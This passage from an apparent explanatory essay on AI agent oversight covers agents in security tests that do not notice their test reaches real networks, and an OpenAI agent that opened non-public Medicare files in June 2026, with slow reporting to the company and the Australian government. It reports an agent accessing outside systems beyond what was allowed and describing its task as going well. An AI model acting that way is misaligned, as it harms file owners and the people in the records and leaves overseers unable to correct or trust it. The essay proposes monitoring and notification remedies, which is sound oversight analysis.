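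Agents may not follow even a good instruction of this kind. In the failed runs described earlier, agents seldom acted on evidence against their false beliefs. Those agents were doing other kinds of work, but the result is a reason not to rely on an agent to discover that its test is open.

Asking the operator for confirmation has the same weakness as asking the warehouse supervisor about aisle 7, because an operator who mistakenly believes the test is closed will confirm that it is. Someone outside the test team could verify that the network is isolated before the agent starts and again after any change to the set-up. A fixed list of permitted targets, enforced by software that the agent cannot alter, would work even if everyone involved was mistaken about the network. The list would have to be correct, since the software would let the agent target a real organisation entered on it by accident.

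### The Medicare files

Correct information can also travel up the oversight chain too slowly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

The company found out 32 to 91 days after someone outside opened the files, depending on the exact dates in June and August, and the government found out 10 to 40 days after that. The total delay for the government was between 72 and 101 days. During that time, officials who assumed that nobody outside had opened the files were relying on a belief that had been false since June.

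Each part needs a different remedy. The first needs records of which outside systems an agent has entered, and an alarm that does not depend on the agent recognising that it has gone too far. An agent that treats the access as a normal part of its task might report only that the task is going well, as the robot in aisle 7 did. The second part needs a deadline for telling the owner of the files, counted from the day the company first learns of the access. A faster alarm inside OpenAI would not have shortened this part, because the company already had the information by then.

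A company has a legitimate reason to investigate before it reports a breach, since a false alarm could send officials looking for one that never happened, but it can first send a short notice marked as unconfirmed. The NTSB did something similar 50 days after the Austin incident, when it published an account with a warning that the information was preliminary and could change. The owner of the files is the one who can close the access, judge how sensitive the contents are and warn the people concerned, but can't start until the notice arrives.
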